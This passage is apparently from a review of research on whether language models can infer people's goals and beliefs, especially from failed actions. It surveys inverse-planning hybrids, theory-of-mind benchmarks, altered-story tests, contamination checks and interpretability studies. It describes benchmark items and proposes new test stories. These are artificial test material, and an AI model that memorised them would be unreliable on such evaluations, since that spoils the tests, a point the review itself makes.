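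None of these problems tests whether a model can recognise the goal of a failed plan. Gusmão and colleagues excluded incorrect observations, and every full plan ends with the agent reaching its goal. A model that sees every action can therefore infer the goal from the outcome, by working out the final position and picking the goal that matches it. GPT-OSS often did something similar, by checking which facts were true after the observed actions and favouring the goals that contained most of them. This sometimes led it to mistake a halfway stage for the finished result, and a failed plan could mislead it in the same way.

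### Adding a planner

Ying and colleagues designed NIPE so that GPT-3.5 translated each of the 18 scenarios into computer code, and a planning program then calculated how probable Alice's actions would be if each trophy were her goal. NIPE used the noisy policy, with a starting assumption that closer trophies were more likely goals. Its answers had a correlation of 0.93 with people's. When GPT-3.5 answered alone, the correlation was only 0.10, but it could describe the problem well enough for a planner to solve.

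*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes LIRAS, a later system that extends this to pictures. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the instructions and images, and writes a model of the maze and the person moving through it. A planning program then infers the person's mental state, which can include beliefs as well as goals. The researchers tested LIRAS on several versions of the gem game with different rules. The table shows how closely its inferences correlate with people's judgements, and the last column shows how well one half of the human participants agreed with the other.

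| Rule | GPT-4o | OpenAI o3 | LIRAS without the planner | LIRAS | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key per door, same colour | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Two keys per door | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Reusable keys | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Keys open doors of another colour | 0.11 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Two players who co-operate | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

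Without the planner, Gemini had to draw its own conclusions from the model it had written, and it did much worse. This suggests that reading the pictures wasn't the only difficulty. However, o3, a model trained to reason at length, matched the full LIRAS system on four of the five rules and did clearly worse only when keys were reusable. In one of those mazes, a player walks towards a blue key that could open the way to either of two gems. People and LIRAS rated the two gems about equally likely, but the language models usually chose one.

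These tests vary the rules of the game but not the player's competence. LIRAS also assumes that people act roughly efficiently, and it doesn't include the confused goals and short-sighted plans that Alanqary and colleagues model. It might therefore agree with people less if a player wasted a key.

Robots that learn from demonstrations raise the same issue. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, had a language model that can process images suggest what a demonstrator was trying to do. A planner then scored each suggestion by how rational the demonstration would have been if that had been the goal. The robot's success rate in new scenes was 34 percentage points higher than that of methods without this scoring after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three.

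The scoring allows for clumsy or roundabout demonstrations, but its formula assigns zero probability to any demonstration that doesn't satisfy the suggested goal. If a robot using this formula watched Meltzoff's adult, whose hand slipped off the dumbbell every time, it would have to rule out that he wanted to pull the dumbbell apart.

### Letting the language model estimate the probabilities

Planners require exact rules and a list of possible actions, which ordinary stories rarely provide. Some systems instead have a language model estimate P(*a* | *g*). *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses one model call to predict what a person would do under each possible goal, and another to compare those predictions with what the person did.

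Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, go further and have the language model decide what to reason about. The system starts with a simple set of mental states, suggests a few possible values for each, and estimates the probabilities that connect them. If the answer is still uncertain, it considers adding another mental state, such as a belief, or looking at earlier events. It weighs the gain in certainty against the added complexity of the explanation. For earlier hybrids, researchers had to specify these parts in advance, and *Who Knows What* (2026) notes that two of them, BIP-ALM and LIMP, assume household settings where the goals concern the locations of objects.

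The disadvantage is that nobody has set a value for beta. The system's estimates of human error come from what the language model has learned, and Liu and colleagues found that language models predict more rational choices than people actually make. A hybrid that relies on such estimates could treat a clumsy attempt as evidence of a different goal, even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly. AutoToM's preference for certainty wouldn't correct this, because a confident answer can be wrong.

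Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tested a related method, *thought-tracing*, in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*. A language model reads a story step by step and keeps four written guesses about what a character is thinking. After each action, it rates how likely that action would be under each guess, on a six-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The better guesses carry forward, and at the end the model receives a summary of them along with the story.

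MMToM-QA, one of Kim and colleagues' four benchmarks, involves something close to repeated failure. A person looking for an object at home opens cupboards that don't contain it. The questions ask about the person's beliefs or goal. Kim and colleagues replaced the names of rooms and objects with letters so that a model couldn't rely on knowing where people usually keep things. The table shows the percentage of goal questions each model answered correctly.

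| | Alone | Reasoning step by step | Thought-tracing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.8 | 56.1 | 37.8 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.9 | 44.9 | 27.6 | 35.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.6 | 28.6 | 21.4 | 46.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 29.6 | 40.8 |

Kim and colleagues report that thought-tracing improved the main score on every benchmark, but all four models scored lower on these goal questions when they used it alone. The percentages are consistent with a set of 98 questions, so GPT-4o got only two more questions wrong, while Llama got 15 more wrong. The overall gains came from the belief questions, on which GPT-4o rose from 74.5% to 78.4%, and to 93.1% when it also reasoned step by step. Without thought-tracing, OpenAI's o1 scored between 57.1% and 60.2% on the goal questions, depending on its reasoning-effort setting.

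The models often mistakenly identified an object as the person's goal when the person had repeatedly come across it and left it alone. Someone who sees an object several times and keeps searching almost certainly wants something else. GPT-4 had made a similar mistake about Alice and the silver trophy two years earlier. In both cases, the models failed to account for actions the person could have taken but didn't.

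MMToM-QA therefore does include unsuccessful actions, but an agent that finds a cupboard empty can still succeed in its search. None of these language-model studies separately measures how well a model recognises the goal of a plan that has failed for good. Alanqary and colleagues' recordings would make a suitable test, since they come with human judgements from before and after each mistake. A tester could describe the gem game in words, stop just after the agent wastes its key, and ask which gem the agent wants. A model that assumes the agent plans efficiently should switch its answer to the yellow gem, while one that allows for bad planning should still name the red gem.

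## Wrong goal or wrong belief: whether a model's answers fit together

The agents in the gem game fail because they don't plan far enough ahead. People also fail because they are wrong about the facts, and an observer then has to work out both what they want and what they believe.

Suppose a woman comes into the kitchen for something to put on her toast. The jam is in the fridge and the honey is in the cupboard. She opens the cupboard, looks at the honey, closes the door and leaves with nothing. She may have wanted the jam and been wrong about where it was, or she may have wanted something else, such as the honey, and then changed her mind.

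If the observer knew she wanted jam, her trip to the cupboard would suggest that she was mistaken about where the jam was. If the observer knew she wasn't mistaken, the same trip would suggest that she didn't want jam. An observer who knows neither has to infer her goal and her belief together.

Inverse planning can do this by treating each combination of goal and belief as a separate hypothesis. In an example with invented figures, before the woman moves, the observer thinks she is equally likely to want honey or jam, and that there is a 25% chance she wrongly thinks the jam is in the cupboard. The observer also assumes that 90% of the time, people go where they expect to find what they want, and that when they come across a jar, they leave it 10% of the time if they want it and 90% if they don't.

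| | At first | After she opens the cupboard | After she leaves the honey |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants honey | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| She wants jam and knows it is in the fridge | 37.5% | 6% | 19% |
| She wants jam and thinks it is in the cupboard | 12.5% | 19% | 56% |

The observer ends up 75% sure that she wants jam. An observer who assumed she knew where the jam was would be only 50% sure, because someone who knew that and wanted jam would be unlikely to open the cupboard.

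### Sally's search is a failed action

Sally also fails to find her marble, because she looks in the basket and the marble is in the box. Her story is easier than the kitchen scene because her goal is obvious, so the child only has to work out what she believes and predict where she will look.

A small change would turn the story into a test of goal attribution. Suppose Sally leaves a marble in the basket and a toy car in the box, and the other doll swaps them while she is out. Sally comes back and opens the basket. Asked what she wants, an observer who tracks her belief will say the marble, while one who considers only what is in the basket now will say the car.

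### BigToM, forwards and backwards

Most false-belief tests require predicting what a character will think or do from what she has seen. Goal attribution requires the reverse inference, from what she does to the mental state behind it. BigToM, a 2023 benchmark, tested language models on both kinds of inference.

In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) started from a causal template, the outline of a story in which a character wants something, sees something, forms a belief and acts on it. GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times, and the researchers combined each set of sentences into 25 versions, for a total of 5,000 questions.

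In one story, a barista called Noor wants to make a drink with oat milk and fills a pitcher with it. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in another. A model that overlooked the swap would get the second version right by luck, so the main score counts only cases where the model answered both correctly, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

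| What GPT-4 had to infer | Both versions correct | Both correct when the story also states the character's original belief |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards, from what she sees to what she believes | 97% | 90% |
| Forwards, from what she sees to what she does | 79% | 90% |
| Backwards, from what she does to what she believes | 40% | 40% |

One of the backward questions describes a failure that is about to happen. A diver called Mei spots an oyster and believes it contains a pearl. An octopus opens it, and there is nothing inside. Mei then dives to collect the oyster. The question is whether she believes it contains a pearl. She presumably does, because otherwise she wouldn't dive for it.

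Working backwards is harder because the model has to infer from the dive both what Mei believes and whether she saw the octopus. People also found it difficult, answering 82% of backward questions correctly when the character knew the truth and 72% when she didn't. When the original belief wasn't stated, GPT-4 scored 86% and 53% on the same two kinds of question. The other four models generally did far worse than chance, consistently choosing the wrong belief. When GPT-4 first saw a worked example with its reasoning written out, it got both versions right 58% to 65% of the time.

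GPT-4 had written these stories itself, much as GPT-5.1 later drafted CogToM's questions. It evidently had enough information about coffee shops and pearl diving to write plausible stories, but it still did poorly at reasoning backwards about them.

Every model in the study is from 2023 or earlier, so the results are out of date. Still, the gap between the two directions shows that a good score in one doesn't guarantee a good score in the other. Even BigToM's backward questions don't test goal attribution, because the stories state what each character wants.

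### Jason's fruit and the film festival

If a model has a general understanding of how mental states lead to actions, its answers should be consistent with each other. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o for this consistency.

In an earlier draft, Muchovej and colleagues give the example of a person whose partner walks straight to the freezer. If the partner believes it holds only ice cream, the partner probably wants something sweet. This inference depends on the partner's belief, so it would hold even if the freezer contained only peas. The same understanding should also let someone who knows about the belief and the craving predict the walk.

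In the simple task, a man called Jason stands in the corner of a room, with a closed box beside him and a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents, which may be wrong, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open for each of the 243 possible combinations of beliefs, likes and real contents.

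The researchers compared the model's predictions with rules for how a sensible person would act. Under these rules, Jason opens the box in 85% of cases. He crosses the room only when he thinks the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes and the basket has something better.

The second task has the same logical structure but is set at a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and both last two hours. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture of the two, and the character has beliefs about each film's genre. Waiting for the later film replaces walking to the distant basket.

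In the draft by Muchovej and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with the rules in 87% of the fruit cases but only 60% of the film cases. It simply chose the nearer box 74% of the time and the earlier film 45% of the time. Together, these figures show what kind of mistakes it made.

| | Fruit | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the rules favour the distant or later option | 36 | 36 |
| GPT-4o chose that option when the rules favoured it | 34 | 36 |
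| GPT-4o chose that option when the rules didn't | 29 | 97 |

GPT-4o therefore almost never missed a good reason to walk or wait. It erred by predicting walking or waiting when there was no need, and it did this far more often with the films. Muchovej and colleagues suggest that the change from effort to time explains the drop. That makes the result less damaging than it looks, because someone at a festival may not mind waiting for a film, and the researchers didn't ask people what they would predict.

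In both settings, GPT-4o also had to infer the character's beliefs, likes or both from what he did. If its understanding were general, its answers about fruit should have closely matched its answers about films.

| What GPT-4o had to predict or infer | Correlation between the two settings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| What he does | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| What he believes | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
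| What he likes | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| What he believes and likes | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

The lowest correlation is for what Jason likes, the closest of the four to goal attribution. But an observer could give different answers in the two settings and still be reasoning well. If walking is a nuisance and waiting isn't, crossing the room is much stronger evidence of what he likes than choosing the later film. An observer may also start with different expectations about a man's taste in fruit and his taste in films.

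The last test avoids these problems by comparing GPT-4o's answers only with its other answers in the same setting, whether or not they are right. Suppose a man believes the later film is a romance and goes to it, and the model infers that he likes action films. This inference is odd, but it is consistent if the model would also predict that an action fan with the same belief would go to the later film.

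Muchovej and colleagues measured consistency in two ways. In the stricter one, they applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's own predictions to calculate what it should infer from each action, then correlated the results with what it did infer. Consistent answers would give a correlation close to 1, but GPT-4o's correlation was well below that in both settings.

The lenient test was to feed each inferred belief or preference back to GPT-4o and check whether it predicted the action it had explained. It did so between 56% and 89% of the time, depending on the setting and the mental state. If GPT-4o had ignored the action when making its inferences, it would have scored 50%, because each case appears once with each of the two actions. The lenient scores reach 89%, so they don't support Muchovej and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated, but they do show that GPT-4o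 often failed to predict an action it had explained.

#### Newer models

In November 2024, Muchovej and colleagues tested only one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They expect other language models to perform similarly, but the newer evidence gives some reason to doubt this.

A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares GPT-4o with GPT-5 on a false-belief task in which the model knows where an object really is and the character doesn't. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% that the character would look where she believed the object was, however much reasoning the researchers allowed it. GPT-4o's answers varied widely. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering are also more robust on theory-of-mind tests in general. When Ying and colleagues asked models to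 work backwards from a player's moves in the gem game, OpenAI's o3 usually agreed with people far better than GPT-4o did.

None of these studies checks whether a model's predictions agree with its inferences. GPT-5 might pass the tests that GPT-4o failed, but a perfect score on a forward task with an obvious goal isn't enough to show that it would.

### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

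GPT-5 was also more accurate than people on the workshop's task, because people's own knowledge of the object's location affected their answers. Whether this counts in GPT-5's favour depends on the test's purpose.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that researchers disagree about whether language models have theory of mind partly because they mean different things by the term. Some mean that a model gives the same answers as people, while others mean that it reaches those answers by the same computation. A stricter version of the second claim adds that the computation works like a theory, in which the observer uses a model of how mental states cause actions to infer mental states from actions, as in inverse planning.

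A program could look up the answers to thousands of multiplication problems in a stored table and give the same results as someone who can multiply, without doing any multiplication. Similarly, an engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, which psychologists use to check whether a child or an animal recognises its own reflection, even though it didn't recognise its reflection.

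Hu and colleagues think that tests should examine how a model computes its answers. They point out that most of the evidence for theory of mind in language models comes from models giving the same answers as people, while much of the evidence against it comes from slightly altered stories that models get wrong. Both findings could be correct, because a model can match people's answers on ordinary stories by some method other than theory of mind.

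Muchovej and colleagues compare two settings, which is a sensible way to look for a general method. A table of answers about fruit would not help a model answer questions about a film festival. They also allow for a model that reasons about minds differently than people do, provided that it does so consistently.

But Hu and colleagues also warn that models can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with minds, and recommend measuring how well people do instead of assuming they would be perfect. The main weakness of the festival experiment is that it doesn't compare GPT-4o's scores with people's. Psychologists disagree about whether people always reason from a theory. Some think people imagine what they would do themselves, or read mental states fairly directly from what they see. If so, people's predictions and inferences may not fit together perfectly either.

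### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the model's internal computation. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, keeps track of who knows what. In the test stories, two people in a restaurant each fill an opaque container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers paired the stories, copied some of the model's internal activity from one story's run into the other's, and looked at how the answer changed.

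In one example, the correct answer to the original story was coffee, the second drink it mentioned, and the correct answer to the other story was tea, the first drink it mentioned. When the researchers copied activity from the model's later layers, the answer changed from coffee to tea, so those layers seem to hold the answer itself. When they copied activity from slightly earlier layers, the answer changed to beer, which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink mentioned in the original.

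At that earlier stage, the model represented something like "the first drink mentioned", which it later used to look up the drink. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback, and it resembles a cloakroom ticket, with one half on the coat and the other in the owner's pocket. The model uses lookbacks to link each person to a container and a drink. If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, another lookback lets the model add Carla's information to what Bob knows.

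This is good evidence against the idea that the model merely recalls answers to familiar stories. Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in two other models and with stories from BigToM. However, they examined only simple stories that the model had answered correctly. The mechanism also takes a model from what someone has seen to what he believes, not from what he does to what he wants. It could help a model work out what Sally expects to find in the basket, but it doesn't explain how a model would infer from her opening the basket that she wants the marble.

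*On Emergent Social World Models* addresses the broader question of whether models use the same internal components for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the ability to work out what speakers mean beyond their literal words. Across 48 models, scores on the two correlated at 0.68. That could simply mean that better models are better at everything, so the researchers also looked inside 20 of them. They identified the units that responded differently to stories about mental states than to similar stories that didn't involve mental states, such as one about an out-of-date bus timetable. They then switched off up to 1% of each model's units.

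Switching these units off reduced scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics slightly more than switching off the same number of inactive units. This suggests that the two abilities share some mechanisms, but these may not be specific to minds, because the models also got worse at keeping track of objects, and the damage to pragmatics wasn't clearly greater than the damage to general language skills. The extra harm came mainly from switching off units identified using stories about beliefs and economic games. Switching off units identified using stories about moral intent, the set most relevant to goals, didn't cause this extra harm.

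Evidence about goals is therefore thinner than evidence about beliefs. *CoSToM* (2026) describes a method that could help. Researchers have one copy of a model read a dialogue, transfer its internal activity to a second copy, and ask the second copy about the speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions. If the second copy can identify what a speaker wants, the first may have inferred it before any question was asked. Or the first copy may have passed on only the facts, and the second inferred the goal from them.

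### When the model is the one that fails

The same puzzle arises when a language model acting as an agent makes a bad move. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, consider three explanations: the model may misunderstand its situation, prefer the wrong outcome, or fail to act on what it knows and prefers. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid with a key and a locked door. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its moves, then calculated how much worse each move was than the best one available given those beliefs and preferences. This gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, although its position became harder to read from its internal activity. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped the model act on its information, and not just understand the grid better. The estimate of its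 preferences is crude: it predicted only 45% of new moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. The clearest evidence that the model failed to act on what it knew comes from three cases in which it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it. An observer who considered only goals and beliefs would have to conclude that it wanted to hit the wall or didn't know the wall was there.

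## Memorised test items and altered versions

A model can also answer a question about someone's goal correctly because its training data contained that question or a close copy of it, which is called contamination. Psychologists have been publishing their experiments for decades, and according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4's training data probably included the theory-of-mind tests on which it later matched or beat people.

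Memorised answers can inflate a score. Suppose a test has 105 questions, and a model can work out 60% of them but has also memorised the answers to 35. It gets those 35 right, along with 42 of the other 70, and scores 73%. Nobody could tell from the score alone that the model can work out only 60% of the questions.

### How testers look for contamination

As a simple check for ToMBench, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for an example of the Sally-Anne test, the story about Sally's marble, together with its answer. Both models told the story with the marble, the basket and the box, and gave the right answer.

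This proves that the models had learned the story along with its answer, so getting that story right is poor evidence of theory of mind. They may still have been able to reason about beliefs, just as a psychology student who can recite the story can still work out the answer to a new one. The check also reveals little about other tests, because the instruction named the most famous one in the field.

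Testers who have the training data can search it for the test items, usually by looking for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3, but the method requires access to all of the training data and can miss rephrased items. Missing these items matters because *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes experiments in which approximate copies of test items raised scores almost as much as clean data from the same domain.

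A tester who doesn't have the training data can ask the model to write out items from memory, or show it part of an item and compare its continuation with the original. *MuSeToM* (2026), a benchmark built from the stories in BigToM and another test, reports that no model reproduced any of the sampled stories. A match is good evidence that a model has seen an item, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model can learn an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

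A third method uses the model's confidence. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a version called CoDeC, which measures the probability a model assigns to a test item, first on its own and then after other examples. The added examples usually raise the model's confidence on unfamiliar text, but they lower it on memorised text by disrupting recall. The contamination score is the share of items on which confidence falls. CoDeC requires the probabilities a model assigns to words, which testers can't always get. Later training from human feedback can also erase such signals.

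None of these methods measures how much contamination changed the score. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured this by controlling what models saw. He wrote 2,048 four-option programming tasks in which the right answer depended on a private fact that no model could work out. He trained two versions of each of two open models, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks. Accuracy was about 25% on tasks whose facts a version hadn't seen, and 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher on tasks whose facts it had seen. The gains were almost as large when Singh reworded the tasks.

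Rewording a well-known story is therefore not enough to make it new. But testers can't use these figures to subtract a fixed number of points, because the effect varied threefold between Singh's experiments, and a model that can already solve a story has less to gain from having seen it.

### When the object comes with the answer

Memorisation is a particular problem for re-enactment tests. A language model may have read many online descriptions of Meltzoff's toys and what the toddlers did with them, whereas the toddlers had never seen the toys before. The target act for the dumbbell stays the same in most retellings, so a model that has memorised it can still answer correctly. In the Sally-Anne test, by contrast, letting Sally watch the marble move changes the right answer from the basket to the box, and a model that has only memorised "basket" will get it wrong.

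Because a model may have memorised Meltzoff's experiment, a tester who asks what someone was trying to do when his hand slipped off a two-part dumbbell can't tell whether the model inferred the goal or recalled the study. Meltzoff's comparison with children who saw no demonstration wouldn't solve this problem. A model that has memorised the study might name the target act almost every time even when the prompt describes no attempt, so describing one could hardly improve its score.

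### Popcorn in a transparent bag

Altering a familiar story so that the right answer changes can help separate recall from reasoning. In 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief stories about as well as nine-year-olds. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Tomer Ullman, 2023) then tested the same model on altered versions of Kosinski's stories.

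In one original test item, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99% probability that she believes the bag contains chocolate. Ullman then changed the bag to transparent plastic, so Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still gave a 95% probability that she believes it contains chocolate.

In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would look in the basket. Ullman then had both men come back and asked about Mark instead. The model gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, although he had moved it to the box himself.

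The answers also depended on trivial details of the text. When Ullman told GPT-3.5 that Sam is delighted to have found the transparent bag and asked what she loves eating, it favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%. He had originally reported the opposite result because his prompt contained an accidental double space. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but researchers still use Ullman's way of altering stories.

### How much should one failure count?

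Kosinski's stories had produced many successes, but Ullman argues that failures on the altered versions should outweigh the average and not be dismissed as outliers. For example, a machine might answer 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but completely fail on 213 × 261. Its average would be above 99%, but the one failure would suggest that it had only memorised answers. Ullman also thinks researchers should start from a strong presumption that a model lacks theory of mind, partly because people readily see minds where there are none.

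Ullman later co-wrote the main reply, in which Hu and colleagues warn that models can fail for reasons unrelated to understanding minds. To answer the question about the transparent bag, a reader also has to know that people can see through transparent materials and infer that Sam can see what is inside. The story might also be misleading, since readers expect details to be there for a reason, and it still ends with Sam reading the label. In a 2024 study, people also did worse on altered versions, though not as badly as the models.

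The multiplication example has the same weakness. A child who understands multiplication might still get 213 × 261 wrong by forgetting to carry a digit. A single failure is strong evidence only if the altered question requires little beyond the ability under test, which a tester has to check.

### Finding the missing step

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2025) examines why language models fail on the transparent-container story. Its method, SCALPEL, changes the story one small step at a time, with each change testing a different explanation.

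In an example from Pi and colleagues, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted. The model has to complete a sentence about which of the two she loves eating, so it must infer what she likes from her reaction and what she believes she has found. They used 14 such stories and collected 20 answers to each. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
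|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She then looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She then looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She then looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference, so misunderstanding the word probably wasn't the problem. GPT-4 improved most when the story stated that Anna recognised the contents. It apparently didn't infer this from her looking at the container, but could use the information when told.

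Pi and colleagues conclude that the models did more than match familiar patterns, because the final version was no closer to the published stories than the one the models got wrong. They also conclude that the models' theory of mind was less robust than people's, since working out what someone can see and recognise is arguably part of theory of mind.

The last version comes close to giving the answer away. Saying that Anna visualises what is inside produced about half of GPT-4's improvement, even though it doesn't state that she knows what it is. Some of the gain may therefore have come from drawing the model's attention to the ice cream.

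### Newer models and new alterations

By 2026, Ullman's stories had been public for three years and could have been in the training data of newer models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* therefore uses new stories based on the same principles. A model got full marks for a correct answer with sound reasoning, and half marks if its reasoning came close or it corrected itself when the researchers asked why. The table shows the average score, as a percentage, on two questions for each alteration.

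| Alteration | Claude | Claude without reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box is see-through | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| The man can't read the sign | 100 | 75 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| A friend has told him what is inside | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| He filled and labelled the box himself | 100 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 75 |
| The moved flower is in a transparent container | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
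| The moved flower is on top of a container | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone phones to say he will move the flower | 100 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Overall, Claude scored 71% when it reasoned before answering and 50% when it didn't. The researchers think reasoning helps models find answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new way of thinking about minds.

The zeros need more explanation. In the story with the flower on top of a container, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back into the room, the flower is in plain view, so the expected answer is that he will look for it on the suitcase. In its reasoning summary, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and gave the standard answer, the chest, as a model that had learned the usual plot too well would.

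The researchers suggest instead that the answer is obvious only to a reader who can picture the room. The story may also be unclear. Ullman's equivalent says that John looks around the room, but the new story says only that Adu enters, so a reasonable reader might expect him to go to the chest first. Nobody tested the new stories on people, so the scores of zero are weak evidence against the models.

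MuSeToM is a larger test of 18 models. Some of its stories come in pairs that differ only in a clue. The clue justifies a change of belief in one version, but is relevant and too weak to do so in the other. Models that answered directly got both versions right 26.7% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They tended to treat any striking clue as sufficient. How much evidence is enough is partly a matter of opinion, though, and one of the three human reviewers initially disagreed with the others on 31% of the weaker clues.

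### Generating a new story for every test

*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) generates new stories with a program called StorySim instead of using published ones. The tester writes a storyboard that lists the characters, places, story length and a few events that must happen at particular moments. The program fills the gaps with random movements that fit the storyboard.

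In one storyboard, Bob and Alice meet in a room, and Bob sees which room Alice goes to next. Later she moves again without him knowing. The model has to identify where Bob thinks she is. The story has eight characters and 100 events, so an exact copy is very unlikely to be in any training data. Getachew and Saparov also searched C4, a large collection of web pages often used for training, and found no matching runs of five words.

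GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 both scored 100% on five-event stories with the Sally-Anne plot, but GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 87% on random stories of the same length. Familiarity with the Sally-Anne plot may explain the gap, although a random plot could also be harder to follow. Twelve students averaged 96% on StorySim questions, so the stories aren't too confusing for people.

StorySim also includes control questions that don't mention mental states. One test question asks where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. The first control asks where Alice went when she was in the same room as Bob and Charlie, and it has the same answer. A second control replaces the people with objects that someone moves around. Every model, including GPT-5.4, did worse on the question about thoughts than on the first control, so keeping track of movements wasn't the only difficulty. However, the first control specifies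 which event to look for, which makes it easier in another way.

Getachew and Saparov tested models on questions about beliefs, beliefs about beliefs, preferences and goals. Every model scored lowest on goals. In one example, Frank enters room 2 and Bob enters after him. Frank then goes to the hallway and on to room 4, and Bob does the same each time, while five other characters wander about. The question is who Bob is clearly trying to follow, and the answer is Frank.

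The model has to attribute a goal to Bob, because the story never states what he wants. But the goal questions have no control of their own. A tester could add one by asking whose route was most like Bob's, which would show whether a model had trouble with the goal or with finding the pattern among the other movements. Bob also succeeds in following Frank. To test a failed goal, a storyboard could have a door lock behind Frank, leaving Bob in the hallway.

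Ullman foresaw that once a researcher publishes a story generator, a developer can train a model on its output, and the model may learn to handle that kind of story without learning to reason about minds. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem they call *training away*, in which a company updates its model on the examples that critics used to expose its failures. They recommend testing openly available models, whose weights stay fixed after release.

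### What altered failed-action items should vary

To guard against memorisation, a set of failed-action items would have to vary the object, the cause of the failure, and whether the person intended to complete the action in the usual way. Here is one possible set.

| What varies | Story | Ana's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | Ana turns the lid of a jar anticlockwise, and her hand slips off. | Open the jar |
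| Object | A block has a red hole and a blue hole, and Ana's peg fits both. Three times, she brings the peg down just beside the blue hole. | Put the peg in the blue hole |
| Cause | Ana turns the lid of a jar anticlockwise, but dried jam holds it in place. | Open the jar |
| Usual completion | Ana holds a jar of soup over the sink, and soup drips from under the lid. She turns the lid clockwise, and her hand slips off. | Close the jar tightly |

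The peg fits either hole, so a model that uses only the objects has no basis for choosing the blue one. A second version with the misses beside the red hole would identify a model that chooses blue wherever the misses are.

The answer should stay the same whatever causes Ana to fail. If a model recognises her goal when her hand slips but not when the lid is stuck, it may have learned a familiar kind of story about slipping hands.

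The soup jar is the most useful of the four against memorisation, because people who struggle with lids usually want them open. A model that relies on this pattern will say that Ana wants to open the jar. But answering correctly also requires knowing which way lids turn and why a jar drips. Following Pi and colleagues, a tester could add a sentence saying that turning the lid clockwise tightens it. If the model then answers correctly, its earlier mistake was probably about how lids turn. If it still says that Ana wants the jar open, it is probably ignoring what she did.

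A program like StorySim could produce new combinations of objects, obstacles and goals for each test. The tester could keep some kinds of alteration private to reduce the risk that developers train on them.

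## Wording that reveals the goal, and failures shown in video

A story's wording can reveal the agent's goal even if the model has never seen the story before. In "Mara tries to open the jar," the words after "tries to" name her goal. The word "accidentally" is just as revealing, because it means she didn't want what happened.

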